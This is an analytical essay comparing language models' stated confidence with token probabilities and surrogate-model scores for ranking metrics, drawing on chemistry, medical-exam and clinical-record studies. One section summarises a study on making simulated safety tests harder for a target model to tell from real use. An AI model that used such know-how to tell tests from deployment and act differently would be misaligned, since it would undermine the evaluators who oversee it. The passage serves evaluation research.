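Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with closed models in *ChemATP* and asked the models for a number. Their method prompts an unmodified language model with written descriptions of a molecule's atoms, together with labeled examples of similar molecules. The model predicts a property, such as whether the molecule inhibits BACE-1, an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease.

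Zhang and colleagues prompt the model for a short analysis, then "yes" or "no" inside an answer tag, then a number inside a confidence tag. A script extracts the number and uses it as the score for AUROC. They describe the number as a calibrated probability between 0 and 1, but asking a model for a calibrated number doesn't ensure that it gives one. Their prompts also specify a different scale, whole numbers from 0 to 100. The difference in scale doesn't affect AUROC, but the limit to whole numbers can, because it allows at most 101 distinct scores.

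The wording avoids a common mistake by defining the number as P(yes) whatever the answer is, so the evaluator can use it as a class score without converting it. It also requires a number above 50 after a "yes" and below 50 after a "no", so a script can detect violations such as a "no" with a confidence of 80. In the paper's six sample replies, the three "yes" answers have scores of 85, 74 and 78, and the three "no" answers have 34, 35 and 35. The "no" scores suggest that the model may default to a number near 35, but six replies are too few to establish a pattern.

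Some datasets have several labels per molecule. Tox21 covers 12 toxicity pathways and SIDER covers 27 categories of side effects. Zhang and colleagues split these into separate yes/no questions and compute an AUROC for each label. A molecule's score for one pathway is then compared only with other molecules' scores for the same pathway, so a tendency to write higher numbers for some pathways than others doesn't affect the AUROC. Inan and colleagues did something similar for Llama Guard's harm categories by naming only one category in each prompt.

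The closed models had these AUROCs with ChemATP and when answering directly from the molecule's formula string. The BBBP task is to predict whether a compound crosses the blood-brain barrier, and the ClinTox task is to distinguish approved drugs from those that failed clinical trials because of toxicity.

| Closed model | BACE-1, ChemATP / direct | BBBP, ChemATP / direct | ClinTox, ChemATP / direct |
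|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.803 / 0.689 | 0.817 / 0.732 | 0.761 / 0.487 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.844 / 0.733 | 0.807 / 0.730 | 0.751 / 0.322 |
| GPT-5 | 0.897 / 0.748 | 0.873 / 0.869 | 0.886 / 0.752 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.673 / 0.598 | 0.726 / 0.344 | 0.693 / 0.157 |

The stated numbers clearly carry information about the order of the molecules. The strangest result is GPT-5 nano's AUROC of 0.157 on ClinTox. A value that far below 0.5 means the ranking is good but backwards, and reversing every score would give 0.843. The model may have used "yes" for approved when the label meant toxic, or the other way round. That error would have affected token probabilities too. Part of ChemATP's apparent gain on this dataset may therefore come from examples that show the model which answer means toxic. Labeled examples without the chemical descriptions raised GPT-5 nano to 0.430.

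### Unlike scores in one column

ChemATP's main results table puts these AUROCs next to figures copied from other papers. MoMu, GraphMVP and UniMol are trained neural networks, which normally rank molecules by a continuous output. LLM4SD uses a language model to propose rules but trains a decision tree to make the predictions. MolRAG and InstructMol use language models to answer, but ChemATP does not report how they produced their scores.

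On a dataset of compounds tested against HIV, ChemATP has an AUROC of 0.727 and UniMol has 0.808. UniMol may be better at identifying which compounds work, or ChemATP's whole-number scores may rank the compounds less finely. The AUROCs alone can't distinguish between these explanations. If whole-number scores are a handicap, ChemATP can still outperform UniMol despite them, as it does on BACE-1 with an AUROC of 0.897 to UniMol's 0.857.

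The table also appears to mix language models, which has a larger effect. On BBBP it gives ChemATP 0.873 and direct answering 0.492. In the detailed results, the first figure matches GPT-5 and the second matches DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model. When both methods use GPT-5, the scores are 0.873 and 0.869, so ChemATP's advantage nearly disappears. On BACE-1 the same correction reduces the advantage from 0.254 to 0.149.

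A column stating the model and the type of score would make such comparisons possible to interpret. It would be better to ask the open models to state a number too, so that at least one comparison uses the same kind of score for every model. ChemATP's direct-answer baseline does this for DeepSeek-V3.2, although the model's open weights would make token probabilities available.

### The same judgment from logprobs and from a stated number

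*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) used both kinds of score for the same job. It presents a method for making simulated safety tests harder to tell from real use. In these tests, one AI model plays the user and the surrounding software while another, the target, responds. The method drafts and revises each simulated step, then keeps the version that a copy of the target rates as most like real use.

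In one variant, the copy answers "A" for audit or "D" for deployment, and the logprobs of the two letters give P(deployment). In a second, the copy writes P(deployment) as a number. A third variant compares versions in pairs. Ahlqvist and colleagues then showed the target each finished test beside a transcript of real use and recorded how often it picked the test as more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the test in 12% of comparisons without the method, 29% with logprobs, 37% with stated numbers and 30% with paired comparisons.

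So replacing logprobs with a stated number did not visibly hurt performance. The extra eight points are weak evidence that stated numbers are better, because the comparison covers only 50 test scenarios and the paper treats the three variants as roughly equal. The task is also an easier test of the score than AUROC, because the method only has to choose among a few versions of the same step, whereas AUROC compares scores across unrelated items.

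The logprob variant would be hard for most outsiders to repeat, since Anthropic's compatibility interface returns no logprobs. One of the study's two senior authors works at Anthropic. Ahlqvist and colleagues used the pairwise variant for the main experiments, which include GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, partly because it doesn't need logprobs.

ChemATP tries to prevent ties by prompting the model for a number with at least seven decimal places and warning against habitual values such as 0.5 and 0.9. If the later digits are arbitrary, they put tied items in random order. This leaves the expected AUROC unchanged but can raise grouped AP, as it would for the ten messages, even though the digits add no information.

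## GPT-4 and Claude in 2023: stated confidence and a second model's probabilities

ChemATP's confidence tag uses an idea that researchers first studied systematically in 2022 and 2023. They tried two sources of ranking scores: the closed model's stated numerical confidence in its own answers, and token probabilities from a second, open model. These studies all measure answer confidence, so the positives are correct answers. Providers have long since replaced the models tested, but the methods remain the usual baselines.

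### Ways of asking

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced the idea of stated confidence. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to add a line such as "Confidence: 61%" to its answers, using about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labeled with GPT-3's actual accuracy on that kind of problem. On new questions with several correct answers, the stated numbers had a mean squared error of 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the probability of the answer's own tokens. On multiplication and division, the token probability did better, at 0.104 to 0.155. Lin and colleagues tested calibration, not ranking, but they noticed that the model seemed to state only percentages that had appeared in its training data, which matters for ranking.

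Few users of a closed model can fine-tune it this way. A year later, two groups showed that a prompt alone could produce usable numbers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and an open Llama model on factual questions. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, covered arithmetic, law, ethics and common sense as well. Between them they tried these ways of asking:

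| Way of asking | What the model writes | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| One guess | An answer and a number | The number |
| Several guesses | Up to four or so answers, each with a probability | The highest probability |
| Follow-up question | An answer, then a number later in the same conversation | The number |
| Separate question | A number for a given answer, in a new conversation | The number |
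| Step by step | A number for each step of the reasoning | The product of the numbers |
| Words | An answer and a phrase such as "likely" | A fixed probability for the phrase |

Asking for several guesses mainly helps calibration. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for four guesses per science question instead of one, its expected calibration error fell from 0.201 to 0.056. Its score on their ranking measure, a relative of AUROC explained below, got slightly worse, falling from 0.843 to 0.815. Producing alternatives seems to have reduced GPT-4's overconfidence without improving how well its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

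The separate question is based on an analogy with people, who often find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. Xiong and colleagues found that it gave the most consistent improvement for GPT-4, while asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5, and no prompt was best in every case. When Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, a follow-up in the same conversation did worse than a single request, perhaps because the conversation still showed that the answer was the model's own.

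### How well the stated numbers ranked answers

Xiong and colleagues used the plain one-guess prompt and measured an average AUROC of 0.627 for GPT-4 over eight datasets. The average was 0.551 for GPT-3.5 and 0.513 for GPT-3, barely above chance. GPT-4's AUROC ranged from 0.520 on counting objects to 0.810 on grade-school math.

Most of the stated values lay between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. In the most extreme case, GPT-4, reasoning step by step, answered 93.6% of the math problems correctly and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but its AUROC was 0.5 because every answer had the same confidence score.

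The format of stated confidence probably doesn't fully explain its poor scores, since token probabilities did better but were still poor. Xiong and colleagues compared the two on GPT-3, whose token probabilities were visible. With the several-guesses prompt, the probability of the key answer token had an average AUROC of 0.625 over five datasets, compared with 0.542 for stated confidence.

Stated confidence can even outperform token probability. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, compared the two on four datasets in five languages. On the open Llama 3.1 8B, the average token probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.629 for stated confidence. On GPT-3.5, stated confidence did better, with 0.705 compared with 0.651. Xue and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5's better instruction-following, an explanation that is plausible but untested.

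### Llama 2 as a surrogate for GPT-4

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) used the second approach in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*. They took up to 250 questions from each of twelve multiple-choice datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA (elementary science), MedQA (medical exams) and eight school and professional subjects from the MMLU benchmark. GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5, none of which provided token probabilities at the time, answered the questions and stated a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer.

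The surrogate model, a second model with visible probabilities, was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 and Llama 2 each answer the same question. The evaluator then uses the probability Llama 2 assigned to its own choice as the confidence score for GPT-4's answer.

Llama 2 is not given GPT-4's answer. If GPT-4 picks B and Llama 2 picks C with a probability of 0.95, GPT-4's answer gets a score of 0.95. The score therefore measures Llama 2's confidence in its own answer, and it can't separate a right GPT-4 answer from a wrong one to the same question.

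Shrivastava and colleagues also mixed the two scores:

C = (1 − α) × stated confidence + α × surrogate probability

The mixture weight α was set to whichever value from 0 to 1 gave the best average result, which was 0.4 for GPT-4 and 0.6 for Claude. It appears to have been chosen on the same questions used for the reported results, so the mixture's advantage may be slightly inflated.

### An AUC that is not AUROC

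The main metric in Shrivastava and colleagues' study, which they call AUC, measures accuracy when a system may decline to answer if its confidence is low. Coverage c is the share of questions it answers, taken from the most confident down, and A(c) is its accuracy on them. AUC here is the mean of A(c) over all coverage levels from 0 to 1, not the area under the ROC curve. Tian and colleagues use the same measure under the same name.

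AUC is closely related to average precision (AP). If correct answers are the positives, A(c) is the precision among the top-ranked fraction c of answers. AUC averages this precision over all ranks, while AP averages it only over the ranks held by correct answers.

A random ranking has an AUC equal to the model's accuracy, a, and in a large sample a perfect ranking has an AUC of a(1 − ln a). Across the twelve datasets, GPT-4's accuracy averages 0.735 and the AUC of a perfect ranking averages about 0.948. GPT-4's average AUC therefore lies between these two values unless its ranking is worse than random.

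Each cell below gives AUC, then AUROC, averaged over the twelve datasets:

| Closed model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Llama 2 surrogate | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.581 | 0.590 / 0.514 | 0.719 / 0.708 | 0.722 / 0.709 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.655 | 0.735 / 0.637 | 0.763 / 0.671 | 0.772 / 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 0.735 | 0.805 / 0.646 | 0.821 / 0.657 | 0.834 / 0.699 |

The surrogate gave a usable score for GPT-3.5, whose stated confidence was almost useless. For GPT-4 it raised AUROC by only 0.011, or by less if the baseline is the 0.650 that the paper reports elsewhere for GPT-4's stated confidence. Mixing the two scores helped GPT-4 much more than using the surrogate alone, so they must contain partly different information.

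Shrivastava and colleagues got their best result, an average AUC of 84.6% and an AUROC of 0.741 for GPT-4, by replacing the single stated confidence score in the mixture with Xiong and colleagues' score from five repeated samples. Most of the 84.6% comes from GPT-4's accuracy. It is about halfway between the AUC of a random ranking and that of a perfect one, while plain stated confidence gets a third of the way.

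The two metrics can also rank methods differently. The five-sample score without Llama 2 had an AUC of 0.828 and an AUROC of 0.719. The mixture with a single stated number had a higher AUC, 0.834, but a lower AUROC, 0.699. Shrivastava and colleagues emphasize the AUC comparison, which favors the cheaper mixture.

### Breaking ties with random noise

GPT-4 stated only eight different confidence values across all twelve datasets, while Llama 2 produced 1,456 different probabilities. Half of GPT-4's answers had a confidence of exactly 0.9. Because so many scores were tied, Shrivastava and colleagues added a tiny amount of random noise to every score before computing AUC. The noise is too small to reorder answers with different scores, so it only shuffles the tied ones.

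They illustrate the effect with a model that states a confidence of 1 for half of its answers, all of them correct, and 0.5 for the rest, half of them correct. Suppose we want its accuracy at 75% coverage. Without noise, the system has to accept all the answers at 0.5 or none of them, and accepting them all gives 100% coverage and 75% accuracy. With noise, it can accept every answer at 1 and a random half of those at 0.5, which gives 75% coverage and an accuracy of 0.625/0.75, or 83%.

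Working this example through for a large sample gives the following values:

| Metric | Tied answers kept together | Tied answers in random order |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, half credit for ties | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.923 |
| AP | 0.917 | 0.949 |

Adding noise doesn't change AUROC on average, because half credit for tied pairs already equals the average over random orders. AUC and AP rise because accuracy falls gradually through the tied group, from 100% at its start to 75% at its end, while the calculation without noise uses 75% throughout. Both would fall if the tied group were more accurate than the answers ranked above it, but that is unusual if the scores are useful.

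Adding noise to GPT-4's stated confidence raised its average AUC from 78.8% to 80.5%. This gain is legitimate, because a system can decline a random half of its tied answers. But switching to Llama 2's probabilities raised AUC by only about as much again, from 80.5% to 82.1%.

Breaking ties with a single draw of random noise also makes the result depend on chance. Suppose 66 of 250 answers are wrong, and 125 answers, 25 of them wrong, share the same score. Ordering those 125 at random gives an AUROC with a standard deviation of about 0.013. Computing the expected value directly avoids this variation.

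Llama 2's probability breaks ties much better than noise does. With α set to 0.001, the mixture keeps GPT-4's stated order and uses Llama 2's probability only within ties. This raised GPT-4's AUC from 0.805 to 0.830 and its AUROC from 0.646 to 0.692, about 86% of what the tuned mixture gained. Fixing α at this value also requires no tuning, which removes the doubt about how the authors chose it. The result suggests that GPT-4's stated confidence was weak largely because it was coarse, since separating the ties improved the ranking more than reweighing the values did.

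### Why another model's probabilities can rank GPT-4's errors

Shrivastava and colleagues attribute their result to questions that are hard for most language models because they need rare knowledge or many steps. On those questions, GPT-4 makes more mistakes and Llama 2 spreads its probability over several options. Llama 2's probabilities can therefore be used to identify hard questions, even ones it can't answer itself.

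Their evidence is that better surrogates tend to get the same questions right as the closed model. The correlation with GPT-4's correct answers was 0.39 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.19 for the 13-billion-parameter version. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) offers some indirect support. They trained a simple statistical model to predict a language model's errors from how much its answers changed when the prompt was reworded or reordered, and found that a predictor built for one language model also worked on others. But the predictor still needs answers from the new model, so this shows that changes in answers signal errors in similar ways across models, not that the models struggle with the same questions.

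If shared difficulty is the explanation, a surrogate should fail where the two models make different mistakes. TruthfulQA looks like such a case, because its questions invite popular misconceptions and a weaker model may confidently repeat one that GPT-4 avoids. Llama 2's probabilities ranked GPT-4's TruthfulQA answers with an AUROC of only about 0.54, compared with 0.665 for GPT-4's stated confidence. A surrogate also fails when both models are confident in the same false answer.

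The surrogate should also become less useful as the gap in ability between it and the closed model grows. Once a model correctly answers nearly all the questions that are hard for Llama 2, its remaining errors have little to do with Llama 2's uncertainty. The results are consistent with this, since the surrogate's AUROC was 0.708 for GPT-3.5, 0.671 for Claude 1.3 and 0.657 for GPT-4. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to expect a 2023 surrogate to work on a 2026 model.

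An evaluator who wants a class score should use Llama 2's probability of "yes", perhaps mixed with GPT-4's own score, rather than Llama 2's confidence in its own answer. If GPT-4 labels a message a violation and Llama 2 gives a 95% probability that it is harmless, Llama 2's probability of "yes" is 0.05. Attaching 0.95 to GPT-4's "yes" would rank the message among the clearest violations.

### Surrogates for newer closed models

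In later studies, the surrogate scored the closed model's actual answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) used three open models to score GPT-4o's answers to 3,000 questions about images. Without fine-tuning, the surrogates reached AUROCs between 0.839 and 0.893. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, did best, so size alone is a poor guide to choosing a surrogate.

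Another approach trains the surrogate to resemble the closed model. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, collect several answers to each prompt from the closed model and keep the ones that agree most with each other. They fine-tune the surrogate, a small open model, to imitate these answers until a second network can no longer tell the two models apart. They then run each new answer from the closed model through the surrogate and compute a score from the surrogate's raw outputs at the least certain tokens. They report average improvements of 18.2% in AUROC and 22.9% in the area under the precision-recall curve over the strongest competing methods for closed models.

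Imitation could help with errors peculiar to the closed model, which an ordinary surrogate misses. It could also backfire, because an imitator that has learned a consistent mistake may assign it as high a probability as the closed model does. The evaluator also has to pay for many answers from the closed model before scoring any. Cui and colleagues draw some of their training prompts from the kind of task they test on, so an evaluator with a new task might see smaller gains.

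*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. It examines whether an open model can detect wrong actions by agents, which are models that act by calling software tools or writing code. The agents include two sizes of a closed frontier model not named in the paper. Resampling those two helps little because they repeat the identical call 94–96% of the time.

The surrogate, usually Qwen3 32B, reads the request and the proposed call. In one method it judges whether the call is correct, and the score comes from its probabilities for "yes" and "no". In the other, the evaluator computes how probable the surrogate finds the values in the call, such as a date or an account number. These are some of the AUROCs:

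| Task | Surrogate's verdict | Probability of the values | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding in simulated apps | 0.894 | not applicable | 0.788 |
| Tool calls, basic | 0.733 | 0.633 | 0.703 |
| Nested tool calls | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.620 |
| A required value is missing | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.528 |
| A required tool is missing | 0.592 | not applicable | 0.624 |

The surrogate usually outperforms stated confidence, often narrowly, and the better method depends on the kind of error. Across five datasets combined, the surrogate's verdict beat stated confidence by 0.022 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.043). The advantage was much larger on hard programming problems (0.825 versus 0.598), but that comparison covers only 139 solutions and used a larger open model as the surrogate.

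Zhao and colleagues also separate the effect of using a second model from the effect of the kind of score. They had Qwen3 32B judge the same calls twice, once by stating a number from 0 to 100 and once through the probability of its verdict. AUROC was 0.09 to 0.18 higher with the probability on five of six datasets. A good part of a surrogate's benefit therefore comes from access to its probabilities.

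On some tasks, the probability of the values tends to rank wrong calls above right ones, which puts AUROC below 0.5. For example, if a user asks for an unusual setting and the agent wrongly uses the default, the surrogate may assign the wrong call a higher probability than the right one. Averaging this score with a good one then gives a worse ranking than the good one alone. Zhao and colleagues use labeled examples to set the direction of the score for each kind of task, so the method needs some known right and wrong calls before its scores are reliable.

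## Medical questions and patient records: stated confidence against token probability

Several medical studies have measured both stated confidence and token probability in the same models. Token probability usually ranks better, by a margin that depends on whether the score is an answer confidence or a class score and on how much of the answer fits into a single token.

### Licensing-exam questions

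In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Three were closed models from OpenAI and six were open. They left out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces did not return token log-probabilities in mid-2024.

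The prompt asked for the letter of the correct answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, in a fixed template with no further comment. Each reply therefore supplied two scores, the stated confidence and the probability of the letter's token. Correct answers count as positives. The last two columns below give the average of sensitivity and specificity when each score is split at the cutoff the study found best. This average equals the AUROC of the resulting yes/no score.

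| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Stated, one cutoff | Token, one cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
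| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence, but its results section gives 0.51 to 0.70 for the same two models. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and no analysis in its main text yields 0.68. Its figures cover 2,487 questions and its table covers 2,522, so the abstract may be based on a slightly different set of answers. The discrepancy is small compared with token probability's lead over stated confidence, which is at least 0.14 for every model.

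Stated confidence ranked answers poorly partly because it barely varied. The models gave multiples of five, nearly always above 80. GPT-3.5 was the most extreme, stating 100 for 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. Such a score is already close to a yes/no answer, so reducing it to one cutoff changes AUROC by at most about 0.02.

But ties can't explain the whole gap. Token probability loses 0.04 to 0.06 when reduced to two levels, and the two-level version still beats the full range of stated numbers by 0.08 to 0.20. On these questions, the stated numbers seem to carry less information about correctness, in addition to being coarse. When a model was wrong, its token probability was often spread over several answer letters, while its stated confidence stayed high. The earlier experiment that broke GPT-4's ties with Llama 2's probabilities had suggested that coarseness was the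 main fault.

GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right. A reviewer who checked every answer below the best cutoff for token probability would check about 28% of the answers and catch 87% of the errors. With stated confidence, the reviewer would check about 38% and catch 74%.

The token probabilities were also bunched near 100%, and for four of the nine models the best cutoff rounded to 100%. Bentegeac and colleagues also tried the probability of the whole reply, but it did worse than the probability of the answer letter alone (0.77 against 0.84 for Llama 3.1 70B), probably because most of the reply is template text. Changing the prompt or temperature made little difference. The weakest token results came from small models on exam questions from mainland China, where Phi-3-Mini's AUROC fell to 0.56.

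### The same comparison with class scores

Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, found a much smaller gap. They tested six open models on four sets of exam questions and one set of questions about patients' social circumstances, drawn from hospital notes. They reduced every question to two options, the right one and a random wrong one, with A correct half the time. The model wrote its choice, a probability and an explanation. The positive class is "A is correct", so these probabilities are class scores.

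Token probability beat stated probability by an average of 0.035 in AUROC across the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Llama 3.1 70B answered US licensing questions in both studies, with a gap of 0.26 in the first and 0.031 in the second.

The change of target explains most of this. A class score includes the model's answer, and a model that is usually right ranks most items correctly on the strength of the answer alone. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the AUROC of the bare letter equals the model's accuracy, which makes it possible to see what each kind of score adds. These are the results on the US questions:

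| Model | AUROC, letter only | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | AUPRC, stated | AUPRC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.902 | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.892 | 0.918 | 0.941 | 0.919 | 0.936 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.776 | 0.806 | 0.854 | 0.808 | 0.850 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.922 | 0.829 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.895 | 0.899 | 0.903 |
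| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.963 | 0.932 | 0.966 |

On average, stated confidence adds 0.024 to the AUROC of the answer letter alone, and token probability adds about 0.058. An AUROC of 0.93 from stated confidence may therefore come almost entirely from the answer letter, as it does for Llama 3.1 70B. Readers can't tell this if a paper reports only the AUROC, but reporting accuracy beside it would easily fix that.

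Stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token probability for only one model, Qwen2 72B, and only on this dataset. (The paper's text names Llama 3.1 as the exception, but its table shows Qwen2.) The difference was 0.009, well within the variation between runs. The significance tests use only three runs per model, each at a different temperature, so the consistency across models is better evidence than any single p-value.

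### When positives are rare

Most patients don't have the disease in question, so it is unusual in medicine for half of the answers to be positive. Gu and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by reordering the options in the US questions, without changing any wording, so that A was right in 5%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of them. For most models, token probability's lead over stated confidence in AUPRC grew as A became rarer. The lead hardly changed above 50%.

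The arithmetic of precision accounts for this. With recall R, false positive rate F and a share π of positives,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose that both scores can reach a recall of 0.80, with a false positive rate of 0.05 for token probability and 0.10 for stated confidence. These invented rates stay the same at every π, and so does AUROC, but precision does not:

| Share of positives | Precision, token probability | Precision, stated confidence | Gap |
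|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.941 | 0.889 | 0.052 |
| 5% | 0.457 | 0.296 | 0.161 |

Ties at the top of the ranking make this worse. Suppose a model gives its highest class score, 95, to 60% of the positives and 5% of the negatives. In balanced data, 92% of that group is positive. With 5% positives, only 39% is, and the evaluator can't set a stricter threshold. Token probabilities would allow stricter thresholds within the group. Correspondingly, Gu and colleagues' curves had coarse steps for stated probabilities, which were usually given to the nearest tenth, and barely visible steps for token probabilities.

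Swapping options changes only how often A is right. The model may also know less about a rare disease, which the experiment doesn't cover. But small models had larger gaps between the two scores than large ones, so weaker knowledge would probably widen the gap further.

### Diagnoses from patient records

A model may have learned the answer to an exam question, but a patient's record usually doesn't settle whether the patient has sepsis, so the model has to estimate a risk. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested such estimates on 660 hospital patients. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43%, an arrhythmia in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%.

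The study converted vital signs and laboratory values into text and derived three class scores from each of two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. The first score was the model's stated probability of the diagnosis, given as a percentage. The second came from the token values for the letters "A" and "B" when the model answered a question with the options "A. Yes" and "B. No". The third came from XGBoost, a conventional classifier built from decision trees, which took as input the model's embeddings, the internal numbers that represent the text. The baseline was XGBoost trained on the raw measurements.

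Neither stated probability nor token probability ranked patients better than chance. Mean AUROC was 0.509 for stated probability (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.531) and 0.499 for token probability (0.478 to 0.519). The embeddings did much better and nearly matched the baseline on sepsis, but that method needs labeled patients and access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used with a closed model.

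Gao and colleagues conclude that next-word probability is not pre-test probability, the chance, before test results are in, that a patient has a disease. A language model learns which words tend to follow others. Pre-test probability depends on how common the disease is and how the patient's findings change the risk. Nothing in ordinary training makes the model's probability of "Yes" match how often similar patients have sepsis.

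This argument is convincing about calibration, but it doesn't explain an AUROC of 0.5, because a badly calibrated score can still rank sicker patients first. The token scores also look odd, because they all fell between 0.323 and 0.337. A model that can't choose between two options should give each about 0.5. Normalizing over three nearly equal values would give about one third, so the scores may have been extracted incorrectly. I would not treat this result as strong evidence against token probabilities for patient records.

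Bigan and Dufour's results are more encouraging. With ten labeled patients in the prompt, the token probabilities of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B reached AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.94 for death from sepsis, spread of gastric cancer and type of leukemia. With fewer than 50 training patients, the two models outperformed conventional methods on average, in both AUROC and average precision. These results show that token probabilities can rank patients, but the labeled examples may not explain all of the difference from the earlier study, which used different models, outcomes and prompts.

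Models' stated risk estimates have also improved, although the studies are hard to compare. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict hospital discharge and transfer to intensive care. Without examples in the prompt, AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.63, compared with 0.85 and 0.89 for trained decision trees. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3 Instant state the risk of death for 435 intensive-care patients with a brain hemorrhage, 86 of whom died. AUROC was 0.861 to 0.874, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.913 for XGBoost.

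Part of the improvement must come from the task, because the hemorrhage data included coma scores and pupil reflexes, which are strong signs of danger, while the discharge data consisted largely of demographics and logs of staff activity. GPT-5.3 also received all 435 patients in one batch, so it could compare them before scoring them. An evaluator who sends one patient per request might get a worse ranking.

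The same experiment shows that a prompt can shift stated risks without reordering them much. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-5.3 flagged 97% of the patients who died and 44% of the survivors at a threshold of 0.5. When Kuo and colleagues added examples only of patients who had died, the model flagged 99% and 62%, but AUROC fell only from 0.874 to 0.861.

Converting a stated number into a class score remains a source of error. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study of fractures in children's wrist X-rays, applied the usual conversion to the confidence of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reported AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.52. Gemini gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images, so its score depended almost entirely on its yes-or-no answer. GPT-4o mostly gave high numbers with "yes" and low numbers with "no", as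 if the number already meant the chance of a fracture. The conversion subtracts the number from 100 when the answer is "no", so "no, 10" becomes 0.90, the same score as "yes, 90". GPT-4o's AUROC may therefore reflect the conversion as much as the model.

### Longer answers, more labels and newer models

Both exam studies asked for a one-token answer with no reasoning before it, the setting that most favors token probability. Gu and colleagues left out step-by-step prompts because token probabilities are hard to extract from such replies.

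The advantage is less reliable when the model writes a diagnosis in its own words. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 confidence scores on such answers, showing the model between 1% and 100% of each case. Some methods in which the model rates its own answer did better than token and sampling scores on two sets of doctor-patient dialogues, but markedly worse on cases adapted from licensing questions. One of the four self-rating methods reads the token probability of "true", so the comparison isn't entirely clean. Free text also splits the probability of one diagnosis between several wordings, much as "Yes" and "yes" split it in a one-word answer.

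Tasks with more labels cause problems too. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) tested two related open models on sorting over 17,000 images of colorectal tissue into nine types. MedGemma, the medical version, stated the same confidence for 96% of the images, and its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was 0.499 on one set of patients and 0.528 on another. Gemma 3, the general model it derives from, stated nine different confidence values and reached an AUROC of about 0.70.

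MedGemma's token probabilities did not solve the problem. They looked better than its stated confidence on the first set, but worse on images where the interface's top 20 tokens included all nine labels. The top-20 limit is harmless for yes/no questions but can evidently distort a comparison with nine labels. A restructured prompt helped more, making MedGemma's stated confidence useful for choosing which images to send to a specialist. The researchers had rejected that prompt earlier because it gave slightly less accurate labels.

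Outside medicine, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) again found that token probability ranked answers better than stated confidence did, in English and in African languages. But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which score ranks answers better can depend on how the scores are measured, even when the answers are identical.

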